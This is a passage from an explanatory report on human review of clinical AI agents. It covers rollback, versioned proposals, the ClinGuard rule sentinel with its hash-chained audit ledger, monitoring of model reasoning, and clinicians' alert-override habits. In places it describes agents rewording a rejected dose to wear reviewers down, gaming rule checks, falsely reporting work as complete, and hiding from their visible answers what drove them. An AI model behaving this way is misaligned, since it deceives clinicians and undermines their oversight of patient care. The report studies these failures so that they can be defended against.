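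Software can also record expired proposals as rejections. When a programmer runs Code Mode's cleanup function, it marks old paused runs as rejected, which would inflate any later count of refusals.

### Sagas and compensating actions

In a chain of approvals, a reviewer may reject a step after earlier ones are complete. In the saga pattern, each step takes effect on its own and has a compensating action prepared to counteract it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. AWS's *Agentic workflow patterns* proposes treating a chain of AI prompts this way.

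Suppose the software has booked a blood test for the heart-failure patient and then a taxi to the clinic, and the doctor rejects the follow-up plan. The software cancels the taxi and then the test. This works well because cancelling a booking in time frees the slot at little or no cost.

The pattern works much less well once a drug has been given. The software can cancel future doses of furosemide, but fluids or potassium to offset the dose already taken would be new treatments with their own risks, and a clinician should approve them separately. An automatic saga would skip that approval. The safer design puts any irreversible step last and requires separate approval for it, so no later rejection can require the software to undo it. A doctor who withdraws an approval after colleagues have acted on it faces the same difficulty.

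Code Mode's rollback function follows the saga pattern, working backwards through the completed calls and running a compensating action wherever the programmer has written one. The other calls stay in effect. Cloudflare marks the run as "rolled back" if at least one call was reversed. This label is misleading because a run that cancelled a taxi but could not recall a drug would get the same label as one that reversed everything. Staff would have to read the list of individual calls to find out which ones were still in effect.

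Agents also make compensation harder to plan. In ordinary business software, an engineer knows the steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each. *Agents that act treatise* points out that an AI model chooses its steps as it goes, so the engineer can't list every possible sequence. A hospital can attach compensating actions to tools instead of sequences, and put a gate in front of any tool that has none.

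### A rejected proposal and its second version

The invented heart-failure case shows how these remedies work together. Its software never edits a proposal once it is in the queue. Instead, any change creates a new version linked to the old one.

| Time | Event | Version 1: furosemide 80 mg daily | Version 2: stay on 40 mg, repeat the kidney test today | What has taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
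| 8:00 | Agent A reads the record and makes a proposal | Waiting | | Nothing |
| 9:10 | The laboratory files a much worse kidney result | Waiting, now out of date | | Nothing |
| 9:30 | The doctor rejects the proposal and gives a reason | Rejected and kept | | Nothing |
| 9:35 | Agent A receives the reason, reads the record again and makes a new proposal | Rejected and kept | Waiting | Nothing |
| 9:50 | The doctor approves version 2 | Rejected and kept | Approved | Nothing |
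| 9:51 | The software finds no newer results and sends the test order with its key | Rejected and kept | Order sent, no reply yet | One test order |
| 9:52 | The reply is lost, so the software resends the order with the same key | Rejected and kept | Complete | Still one test order |

The rejection at 9:30 is lossless in both senses. No order has gone out, and version 1 still exists, along with the weights, fluid balance and past doses that agent A collected. The agent can reuse that history in version 2, but it must check for new entries. An investigator could later read both versions, the doctor's reason and the result that prompted it.

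Version numbers also help with proposals that depend on each other. If agents B and C had already drafted a blood test and a patient message based on version 1, each draft would record that version number. When the doctor rejected version 1, the software could put both drafts on hold and ask the agents to reconsider them. This would keep the useful blood test draft while preventing the false message from being sent.

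If another laboratory result arrived at 9:50, just after the approval, the check at 9:51 would find it. The software would then hold the order and show the doctor the new result. This adds a little work for the doctor, but it keeps the software from acting on an approval the doctor might no longer give.

### The same dose in other words

Giving the agent a reason for the rejection helps it revise the proposal, but can also lead it to propose the same thing in a different form. Suppose the doctor writes "80 mg is too much" and agent A then proposes "furosemide 40 mg twice daily", which is still 80 mg a day. A system that checks for exact versions would correctly treat this as a new proposal and send it for review, but a hurried doctor could see "40 mg" and assume the dose had not changed.

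LangChain warns that when a reviewer makes large changes to a tool call, the model may re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or take other unexpected actions. LangChain gives no figures for how often this happens.

The OpenAI toolkit can reject every call to the same tool for the rest of the run. That would stop the 40 mg twice-daily order, but also a revised order that the doctor wanted. It would not stop the agent from using another tool to message the patient and tell him to take two tablets.

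A more precise safeguard would calculate the total daily dose and flag any new proposal that matched or exceeded the rejected amount. The review screen could also show the new proposal beside the rejected one and the doctor's reason for rejecting it. Caldeira recommends limiting how many times a single tool call can return to the user with questions, so that faulty software can't send them indefinitely. A similar limit on resubmissions would prevent an agent from submitting proposals until the reviewer gives in. After two rejections, for example, the system could prompt a clinician to write the order.

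The wording of the reason also affects what the agent proposes next. If the reason is only "Too much", the agent may propose a smaller dose or the same dose split in two. "No increase in total daily furosemide until we know why kidney function fell" rules out both and specifies what has to happen first.

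## ClinGuard: rule checks and a tamper-evident record from Duke

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that first runs each of an agent's proposals through fixed rules, then lets it proceed, returns it to the agent or passes it to a person. General agent software, by contrast, hands the reviewer a proposal more or less as the agent wrote it. The design came from Duke University in October 2026. The paper's five authors include Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. Three of the five are inventors on a pending patent application from Duke that covers the methods.

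ClinGuard handles coordination, such as referrals and discharge paperwork, and gives no clinical advice. The only task it supports so far is finding a patient a place in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. An AI agent gathers the documents and drafts the referral, and ClinGuard controls whether the referral is sent. Wu and colleagues have run it only on old, de-identified records and synthetic patients, and they have not yet built the connection for writing to a commercial record system.

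### Five checks and four verdicts

The agent cannot carry out anything itself. It submits a structured proposal to a program called the sentinel, which applies five checks and stops at the first failure:

1. **Scope and privacy.** Does the agent have permission to use this patient's data and take this kind of action?
2. **Evidence.** Does every claim point to a source?
3. **Policy.** Has the hospital met its own and the insurer's requirements, and does any rule prohibit the step?
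4. **Completeness.** Does the proposal contain everything needed to carry it out, without contradicting itself?
5. **Risk and accountability.** How risky is the action, which person owns it, and who has to sign?

People write the rules, and the sentinel does not learn from the agent's proposals, so an agent cannot gradually train it to be lenient. Someone has to define any clinical idea in a rule by measurements. In the sample rule, circulation counts as unstable if the patient has low blood pressure for more than 15 minutes, is receiving a drug that supports blood pressure, or has a high lactate level. If the blood pressure and drug data are missing, the result is "unknown" and the case goes to the attending physician. Before a rule can block anything, it must pass tests on cases it should catch, cases it should let through and cases it should leave undecided.

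This approach catches only problems that somebody foresaw. A rule against raising a diuretic after a sharp fall in kidney function would have stopped agent A's 80 mg proposal if the hospital had written it and the sentinel had the 9:10 result.

| Verdict | Reason | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The proposal passes all five checks | The action may proceed, once any required person has signed |
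| Revise | Something is missing or needs correcting | The proposal returns to the agent with instructions |
| Veto | A rule prohibits the step | The sentinel blocks it and a person takes over |
| Escalate | The case is too uncertain or too serious for the software to settle | A named reviewer decides |

The software's "Approve" verdict therefore does not replace a human signature. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Administrative uncertainties go to a patient navigator, and high-risk clinical uncertainties go to a credentialed clinician. A case manager is also notified of any referral that a facility has not acknowledged within four hours.

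The worked example shows how "revise" differs from a rejection. A patient needs a nursing facility, but the referral lacks the PASRR form, which records a screening for mental illness and intellectual disability. The sentinel returns the referral with an instruction to attach the form, and the record includes a draft task for staff to complete the form. The episode stays open, and the next attempt gets its own number within it and goes through the checks again. After a veto, by contrast, the proposed step ends and a person takes over the problem. Both verdicts are lossless in the first sense because nothing has taken effect.

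### What the record contains

ClinGuard writes a decision record for every attempt, whatever the verdict:

| Part of the decision record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The episode, the attempt, the type of task, and the written procedure (or "pathway") with its version |
| Trigger and context | What started the work, when the system read the patient's data, pointers to the data and a hash of it |
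| Evidence | The guidelines and policies consulted, with their strength, applicability, contraindications and main findings |
| Rules | The policies and pathway clauses applied, with versions and results |
| Alternatives | Other options, conflicts, and coded reasons for rejecting an option |
| Risk and sign-offs | The risk tier, the autonomy level and the required signatures |
| Verdict | The sentinel's decision and any instructions to revise |
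| Action | The intended actions, where they would go, their status and any reversal |
| Monitoring | Outcome measures, time targets, patient groups for fairness checks, and how often agent and sentinel agree |
| Integrity | A hash of the record, the previous ledger entry's hash and the time |

A smaller entry, the envelope, goes into a ledger that only accepts additions:

| Purpose | Fields in the envelope |
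|---|---|
| Identify the attempt | Episode number, attempt number, link to the decision record |
| Fix the contents | Separate hashes of the patient data, the proposal, the sentinel's critique and the action |
| Explain the verdict | The verdict with reason codes, policy versions, pathway version, and a code for the exact build of the sentinel |
| Fix the order | The time and the previous envelope's hash |
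| Show the origin | A digital signature, the signing key's identifier, and a reference to the last hash published outside |

This is a much fuller account than Bodh's log, but most of it concerns the software's reasons. Wu and colleagues criticise ordinary human review because it often leaves no structured rationale, yet their field list has no entry for the reviewer's rationale. The sample sign-off holds a role, a status and a time. ClinGuard also logs the human decision on an escalated case, but a case manager who refused a referral that the sentinel had approved would have no set field for the reason.

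A rejected proposal may also be hard to recover. Wu and colleagues say the record contains the agent's proposal, but none of the fields they list is for its full text, and the record in their worked example holds the new task for staff, not the refused referral. The envelope's hash could verify a surviving copy of the proposal but couldn't recreate a lost one. To make rejection lossless in the second sense, a hospital should store the proposal itself.

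### Three chained entries

A hash works like the digest in the Model Context Protocol: changing one character of the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous entry's hash. The codes below are invented and shortened:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:30, doctor rejects furosemide 80 mg | none | 7c1e |
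| 2 | 9:50, doctor approves staying on 40 mg | 7c1e | 41ab |
| 3 | 9:51, software orders a kidney test | 41ab | e093 |

If someone later changes "rejects" to "approves" in entry 1, that entry's hash becomes 5d20, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will report the mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of agents' permissions that can be checked the same way.

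Someone with full control of the log can hide the change by recalculating entries 2 and 3 as well. The new chain is consistent throughout and ends in, say, b8f6. Only someone who had kept the old final hash, e093, elsewhere could detect the change. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for screening AI-assisted genome design, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so entries 1 and 2 alone would look like a complete log.

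ClinGuard's design therefore calls for a signature on each entry, storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. The witness can't confirm entries made since the last publication, so the interval between publications matters. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit, and reserve public blockchains for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. Such logs have no settled format, though Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, has proposed one as an internet standard.

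None of this ensures that an entry is true. If a colleague approves an order under the doctor's login, the chain preserves the false name. Bindschaedler and colleagues also don't guarantee that their system's record is complete, since a recorder cannot protect an event that never reached it. ClinGuard partly addresses missing entries by "failing closed", which means it authorises no change if it cannot write to the ledger. Bodh carries on in the same situation. ClinGuard's choice protects the record, but a ledger fault could stop every referral in the hospital, so staff would need a manual fallback.

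### Fixing what the system knew

ClinGuard also hashes the patient data before the agent makes its proposal. In the heart-failure case, the 8:00 hash would cover the patient's weight, his 40 mg dose and the earlier kidney result. If someone later added the 9:10 result to claim that agent A had ignored it, or removed an inconvenient result that the agent did have, the hash would no longer match.

An investigator still needs the original data to compare with the hash. The worked example stores pointers to the patient's record, including a search for the latest creatinine result, a measure of kidney function. The same search a day later might return a newer result. The investigator could tell from the mismatch that the data had changed, but not what the agent had seen, so the hospital would need a saved copy or a record system that can reproduce earlier versions.

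Freezing the data also has a clinical drawback. The sentinel can fairly check a proposal against the data available at 8:00, but the doctor has to decide what is safe at 9:30. The sentinel can reject a proposal based on a snapshot that has since been replaced, but Wu and colleagues do not say whether a new laboratory result triggers a new snapshot while a proposal waits for a signature.

### Earning and losing autonomy

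ClinGuard has three autonomy levels. At Level 0, or shadow mode, the system drafts but executes nothing. At Level 1, a person must approve each execution. At Level 2, the system may carry out certain low-risk administrative actions alone. A hospital grants a level separately for each type of task, pathway version and unit, so success on one ward does not raise the agent's level on another.

In the sample pathway, sending the referral packet is eligible for Level 2 if all checks pass, but choosing the facility always needs confirmation. Sending the packet may be administrative, but it discloses medical records to an outside organisation, and Waghmare and Sufi put such disclosure in their most serious class for reversibility. The worked record is stricter than the pathway and requires a case manager's signature.

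A "circuit breaker" lowers the level automatically. A failed delivery, a missing acknowledgement or a cluster of vetoes can trigger it. The design target for these triggers is a response within seconds, and they can stop an action already under way. Slower trends, such as a widening gap between patient groups, show up over a rolling window, normally seven days. They can lower the level for later work but can't stop an action in progress.

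One of those trends is how varied the sentinel's verdicts are, which ClinGuard measures with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each verdict. If every verdict is "approve", H is zero. With 82% approvals and 18% revisions, H is about 0.47 using natural logarithms. The alarm goes off when H moves well away from the unit's baseline, or when approvals reach 100% without a recent policy change. Either could mean the agent has found a way to satisfy the rules without doing the work properly.

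A local baseline is more defensible than Dhanave's fixed limits of 0% and 30% rejections, because a well-tuned agent may warrant nearly constant approval. But entropy does not depend on which verdict is common. If a unit went from 82% approvals to 82% revisions, H would stay at 0.47, and other measures would have to detect the change. The alarm also tracks the sentinel's approvals, not the clinicians', so it would miss a doctor who signed everything without reading it.

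### The bench test

To test the checks, Wu and colleagues took 200 proposals based on synthetic patients and 100 based on records from a real hospital. They made five faulty copies of each. A fault counted as intercepted only if the expected check reacted to the faulty copy and not to the original.

| Planted fault | Intercepted, synthetic patients | Intercepted, real records |
|---|---|---|
| Required item removed | 56.5% | 37.0% |
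| Invented policy cited | 99.0% | 100% |
| Step taken before its conditions were met | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated patient data | 100% | 100% |
| Unfinished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% of 1,000 | 87.4% of 500 |

The figures in the first row are low because neither set of records contained the required screening form, so the originals already failed the check that the planted fault was meant to trigger. Taken literally, the counting rule would then give 0%, and the paper does not explain the finer comparison that produced the 56.5%. Removing the item still changed "revise" to a hard block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the real ones.

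Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checks themselves, so the near-perfect scores elsewhere show only that the checks work as built. The test doesn't measure how many of a hospital's ordinary mistakes they would catch.

In a separate load test of 674 proposals, the sentinel approved none, partly because forms, insurance records and contact details were missing. Nearly all the proposals went back for revision, two or three times on average, and all ended in an escalation or a veto. Only about a fifth involved a hard block, and 5% (about 34) involved a hard block for safety or financial reasons. In live use, staff would have received all 674 cases. The check on human signatures never ran, because none of the proposals listed a required signature.

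The checks were quick. Governance took 0.74% to 0.98% of transaction time in the main test and 4.03% in a simulated rush at shift changes. A typical transaction lasted about 25 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the AI model. These figures leave out human review of escalated cases, which is likely to take longer than the checks.

Another study provides some evidence that a rule gate reduces harm. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of AI agents on 360 brain-tumour cases. With a safety gate, 3.9% of recommendations were harmful, compared with 11.7% without it. The gate also increased needless deferrals by 4.3 percentage points. This was also a benchmark, with no patients under treatment.

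Duke's planned trial would move ClinGuard into live care. Hospital units would start with usual care and switch to the system at randomly chosen times, first in shadow mode and then with human approval for every action that leaves the hospital. The main outcomes are how long it takes to settle a placement and the amount of repeated work. Wu and colleagues would also track near-misses, safety interceptions and differences by language, insurance, site and unit. The plan stops at Level 1, so it would not test the agent acting alone, and none of the listed outcomes measures whether reviewers' decisions were right.

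### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

A tamper-evident record can preserve an AI-written explanation exactly, but the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or simply stated that the wrong answer was correct.

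The bare statement misled all three models more often than the invented evidence did. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested answer 49% of the time after the statement and 21% after the invented evidence. In a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' visible responses did not mention the bare statement in 73% to 93% of cases. Their reasoning traces (longer working notes) mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases across both kinds of sentence.

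Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another model look for the corrupted decisions. It caught 78% of them by reading one open model's trace when told what to look for, but at most 32% by reading any model's visible responses. The companies that make the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a hospital that uses these models can usually save only the less informative visible response. For example, Agent A might copy "discharge on 80 mg" from an outdated note and then justify the dose entirely by the patient's weight.

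In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of 35 medical AI papers relied on a model's written reasoning as a true account of its decision. They consider such reasoning useful for communication and monitoring, but want separate tests before anyone treats it as an explanation. They also cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, since a model may omit a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores the proposed action and the sources used but leaves out the reasoning text, partly because that text differs between models and may contain private information.

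### Decision2Care: recording the options and their probabilities

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach in Decision2Care, a system published in November. At each step, its model gives a probability for every option on a fixed list, without writing an explanation. A separate program then applies simple rules, such as taking the most probable action or ordering a test if its probability is at least 0.5. The system saves the questions, probabilities, rules, actions and results.

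In one case, a patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. Decision2Care at first gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89, although the organ was gone, and a blood clot in the lung 0.05. The clot's probability was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

The system is also fast enough to repeat a decision with one result removed. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source made no difference. This test is better evidence of what the diagnosis depended on than a model-written explanation that mentions the enzymes. Among 546 past emergency admissions, Decision2Care gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence in four, and Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging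 report. Removing that report corrected the diagnosis in three of the four cases.

Its overall accuracy was 86.5%, against 86.1% to 91.7% for agents that reason in text, so the clearer record did not greatly reduce accuracy. However, it can choose the right answer only if that answer is on the list, and Bao and colleagues have not shown that answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Removing a result shows whether the decision depended on it, but not whether the model gave it a medically sensible weight.

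A doctor reviewing agent A's proposal could use both ClinGuard's and Decision2Care's records. ClinGuard's would show which hospital rules the proposal passed, and Decision2Care's shows how strongly the model favoured it over the alternatives. Bao and colleagues intend their record to help clinicians approve, modify or reject orders, but no clinician has yet used it for this in live care.

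## Reasons for overriding medication alerts, and what a reviewer should record

ClinGuard's record has a place for nearly everything about a decision except the human reviewer's reason. Hospitals have plenty of experience asking for reasons, because prescribing software has long prompted clinicians to explain why they are overriding its warnings.

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of bleeding. The software finds the pair in a table of known interactions and shows an alert before the order goes through. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and place the order anyway. Many systems then show a menu of coded reasons for the override, such as "will monitor" or "benefit outweighs risk", and some add a box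 for free text.

A medication alert holds up the doctor's own order, so the quickest way to continue is to override it. At an approval gate, the software's proposal is held up instead, and approving it is quickest. The habits that lead to careless overrides of alerts would therefore lead to careless approvals at a gate.

### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected a year of interaction alerts from ten US sites for *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019). Clinicians overrode 91% of the 3.1 million alerts shown in 2016, with rates ranging from 65% to 95% across sites.

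Many alerts are wrong for the particular patient, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Someone has to read the charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, picked eight overrides from each at random, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. These practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts that remained.

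Overrides of kidney warnings look much worse. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014), prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts about drugs and poor kidney function. The researchers checked 289 of those overrides and considered 29.4% appropriate. Most of the appropriate ones involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function around the safety threshold for a drug such as hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic like furosemide. The doctor in the discharge case also has to decide whether a poor kidney result is a passing dip or a real decline.

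More specific alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% when the patient had a previous prescription or record of such a painkiller, and about 4% (37 of 949) without one. Clinicians may have taken earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. Wright and colleagues consider previous tolerance an important clue but not a guarantee of safety.

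Repeated false alarms can also make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss important ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026).

Even counting overrides takes care. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), many physicians changed an order after an alert and then prescribed the original drug again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. An approval gate needs a similar rule, because if the doctor rejected agent A's 80 mg proposal and a colleague ordered 80 mg by hand that afternoon, the gate's log would show a successful rejection even though the patient received the dose.

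### What the menus collect

Clinicians at the ten US sites recorded about two million reasons. The shares below come from Wright and colleagues' counts:

| Kind of reason | Share | Example from a menu | What a later reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | "Will monitor patient for interaction" | Whether anyone ordered the monitoring |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | "Inaccurate warning" | What was inaccurate |
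| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | "No good alternative" | Which alternatives the prescriber considered |
| Patient tolerated it before | 6% | "Patient tolerated before" | When, and at what dose |
| Unrelated to drug interactions | 4% | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | Why the prescriber overrode this alert |
| Someone else's responsibility | 3% | "Defer to pharmacist" | Whether the pharmacist knew |

One site supplied two-thirds of these reasons because it was large and required an answer. The share of each reason therefore depends heavily on that site's menu of 16 options.

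Half of the 177 different options across the ten sites had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites also used the same list for allergy, pregnancy and dosing alerts, and some had software that allowed only one list. Clinicians chose an irrelevant option about 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the first item, or any item, to get past the screen. They did not measure this directly, but "patient is not pregnant" is unlikely to be a clinician's real reason for combining warfarin with an antibiotic.

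When giving a reason is optional, clinicians skip it for most overrides. At the eight sites that made it optional, they gave a reason for about 37% of overrides. The length of the menu doesn't fully explain the missing reasons. Clinicians gave a reason for 12% of overrides at the site with 100 options, but for 8% and 82% at two sites with only three options.

A compulsory or prominent default reason can fill the record without explaining the override. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined overrides in Saudi Arabia between 2015 and 2017. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. That phrase only restates that a physician overrode the alert, so about four in five overrides had no useful explanation.

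On other menus, clinicians mostly choose reasons that promise later action. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 661 of those overrides, they said they would later repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. In 188 cases, the reason was "Will review chart." A reviewer who gave that reason at an approval gate would have decided before looking at the evidence.

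### Free text

Typed reasons can include facts that a menu's designers did not anticipate, but compulsory text boxes also produce meaningless entries. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users typed a space or random characters to move on. Alsaidan and colleagues found nonsense characters in 68% of free-text entries. When the box is optional, people mostly leave it blank. Prescribers in Slight and colleagues' study chose "other" in 19.7% of cases but typed an explanation in only 3.6%.

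The other shortcut is copying text, which is useless when it contains nothing specific to the patient. "Reviewed and agree" could go into any record, unlike "potassium 4.1 today, dose unchanged since March".

The few comments people write can still be valuable. Clinicians left 98 in the blood-pressure study. Some said that another doctor was responsible, that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, or that the alert interrupted the visit. Each of these problems needs a different fix, and a count of overrides wouldn't have shown any of them.

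Wright and colleagues recommend that alerts offer a few accurate override reasons written for the particular interaction, with optional free text. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and likewise separated the common reasons by type of alert. Wright and colleagues also want the alert to offer the next action. A doctor who intends to monitor warfarin should be able to order the blood test from the same screen, and a doctor who defers to a pharmacist should have to name the pharmacist, who then approves the order. Only one of their ten sites let users order precautions from the alert, and only for a few interactions.

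### Two existing formats for feedback

The CDS Hooks feedback message is one existing format for recording how a clinician responded to a computer's advice. Separately, ONC, the federal office that writes US certification rules for health-record software, requires certified software to let users give feedback on some kinds of decision support and to make that feedback available for export. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum contents of that feedback.

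| Information | CDS Hooks message | US certification minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The advice | Identifier of the card | The intervention |
| The response | Accepted or overridden | Action taken |
| The reason | Optional code, comment or both, for overrides only | User feedback, if any |
| The person | Not in the message | User |
| The time | Date and time | Date |
| The place | Not in the message | Location |

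Neither format requires a reason. In CDS Hooks, the card can include the menu of override reasons, so the service that gives the advice may also write the list of reasons for rejecting it. Clinicians can give other reasons in a free-text comment. The message has no separate outcome for advice that the clinician accepted with changes. If the clinician ignores the card, HL7 specifies that the record system sends nothing, partly because the clinician may still act on the card later. The service then can't distinguish an ignored card from one that the system never displayed.

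The certification requirement for feedback, in 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers "evidence-based" interventions but not "predictive" ones, which leaves a large gap for AI. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines predictive software as having models that derive relationships from training or example data. ONC originally proposed requiring feedback for both categories, but according to Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress*, the final rule kept the requirement only for evidence-based interventions. A fixed warning about warfarin would therefore need a feedback function, but a dose recommendation from agent A, which is built on a trained model, probably would not.

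ONC published a rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that it keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions and moves it to 170.315(b)(11)(ii)(B). The revised criterion takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It no longer requires developers to supply background information about evidence-based and predictive interventions, or to manage the risks of predictive ones. Hospitals that want the information or the risk management will have to ask for it in their contracts.

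These rules cover what certified software must be able to do, and they don't require doctors to explain their decisions. A hospital that buys an AI agent can still require reviewers to record their reasons, but it can't assume that certified software will include a place to do so.

### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

A reviewer who reads the AI's proposal and explanation before deciding may repeat them. One remedy is to record the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's.

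*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. To test it, the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as the reference answer for each of 552 patient-trial pairs. All five judges used GPT-5, with different instructions. The researchers then asked one clinician to check 32 pairs without seeing the panel's answers.

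The clinician disagreed with the panel on 15 pairs. For each of those, the researchers showed the clinician both verdicts, the five judges' reasoning and one to three other explanations that supported the panel. The clinician could change the verdict, keep it or mark the case as ambiguous, and had to write a one-line reason. The clinician changed four verdicts, kept one and marked ten as ambiguous.

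Agreement was 53% at first. After the second look, it was 97% if ambiguous cases count as agreement, or 81% if they count as half. If the researchers had saved only the final answers, the record would not show most of the original disagreement.

The one-line reasons also explained the disagreement. Many concerned facts missing from the patient's chart. One was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit". A strict reading made the patient ineligible if a fact was missing, but the panel was willing to leave the fact to be checked at the visit. A hospital with the same pattern would need a policy on missing information, since replacing the AI model would not resolve the disagreement.

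This audit doesn't show that judging first leads to better decisions. It used one clinician, synthetic patients and a sample chosen to include many disputed cases, and it had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. On the second look, the clinician saw arguments for only one side, so some of the changes in the clinician's judgments may have come from persuasion.

The method would be easy to apply to the discharge case. Before showing the proposed 80 mg, the screen could display the weight chart, current dose and latest kidney result, and ask the doctor whether to raise, keep, lower or stop the furosemide. Once the doctor chose "keep", the software would save that answer and reveal the proposal. The doctor could still change the decision, but both answers would remain in the record.

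The doctor has to think through every case from the beginning, so the agent saves less time than it was supposed to. A hospital could limit the method to dangerous proposals and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's answer, and a second clinician could check whether those changes were improvements.

### A record for the rejected diuretic

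The following entries are for the first version of agent A's proposal. They leave out the rule checks, which a system such as ClinGuard can record.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal version | Furosemide 80 mg daily, version 1, based on the 8:00 record | What exactly did the doctor refuse? |
| Evidence opened | Kidney result filed at 9:10, opened at 9:30; weight chart, opened at 9:30 | What did the doctor have on the screen? |
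| Decision | Rejected | Did the doctor allow the order to go out? |
| Coded reason | New result since the proposal | How often does this happen? |
| Free text | "Kidney function much worse. No increase in total daily furosemide until we know why." | Why did the doctor refuse it for this patient? |
| What would change the decision | Recovery on the repeat test, or an examination showing that excess fluid caused the decline | When should someone reconsider a higher dose? |
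| Where the fault lay | Data: the proposal was out of date | Who should fix the problem? |
| Reviewer and time | The hospital doctor, under a personal login, 9:30 | Who decided, and which results existed by then? |

The software can fill in the version, evidence, reviewer and time. The doctor selects the decision, code and fault, and types two short entries. "Evidence opened" has to come from the system log because a month later the doctor will not reliably remember which screens were open. The log can show that the doctor opened the result, but not whether they read it properly.

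Coded reasons help the hospital find recurring problems. If "new result since the proposal" appears 40 times in a month, the hospital should make the agent reread the record before each review. The agent also needs the free text to know what to avoid in its next proposal, which is why the reviewer uses it to rule out any increase in the total daily dose. The menu for dose changes could be short: new result, wrong or missing data, wrong dose for the data, patient's wishes or circumstances, another clinician is deciding, and other. If the reviewer chooses "another clinician is deciding", the system should require that clinician's name and send them the case. "Will monitor" should not be on the menu. In the discharge case, the repeat kidney test belongs in version 2 of the proposal, where approval produces an order.

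"What would change the decision" resembles what the VERDICT paper calls pivotal conditions. The researchers tested AI trial-matchers by rewriting patient records to remove the reasons the matchers had given for a refusal. The best of the conventional matchers then changed its answer in 65% of cases, and another did so in only 27%. When removing a stated reason leaves the answer unchanged, the reason was at best incomplete. Hospitals can test people's reasons the same way, though less conclusively. If the patient's kidneys recover and the doctor still refuses 80 mg, either the first record left something out or the patient has changed in some other way.

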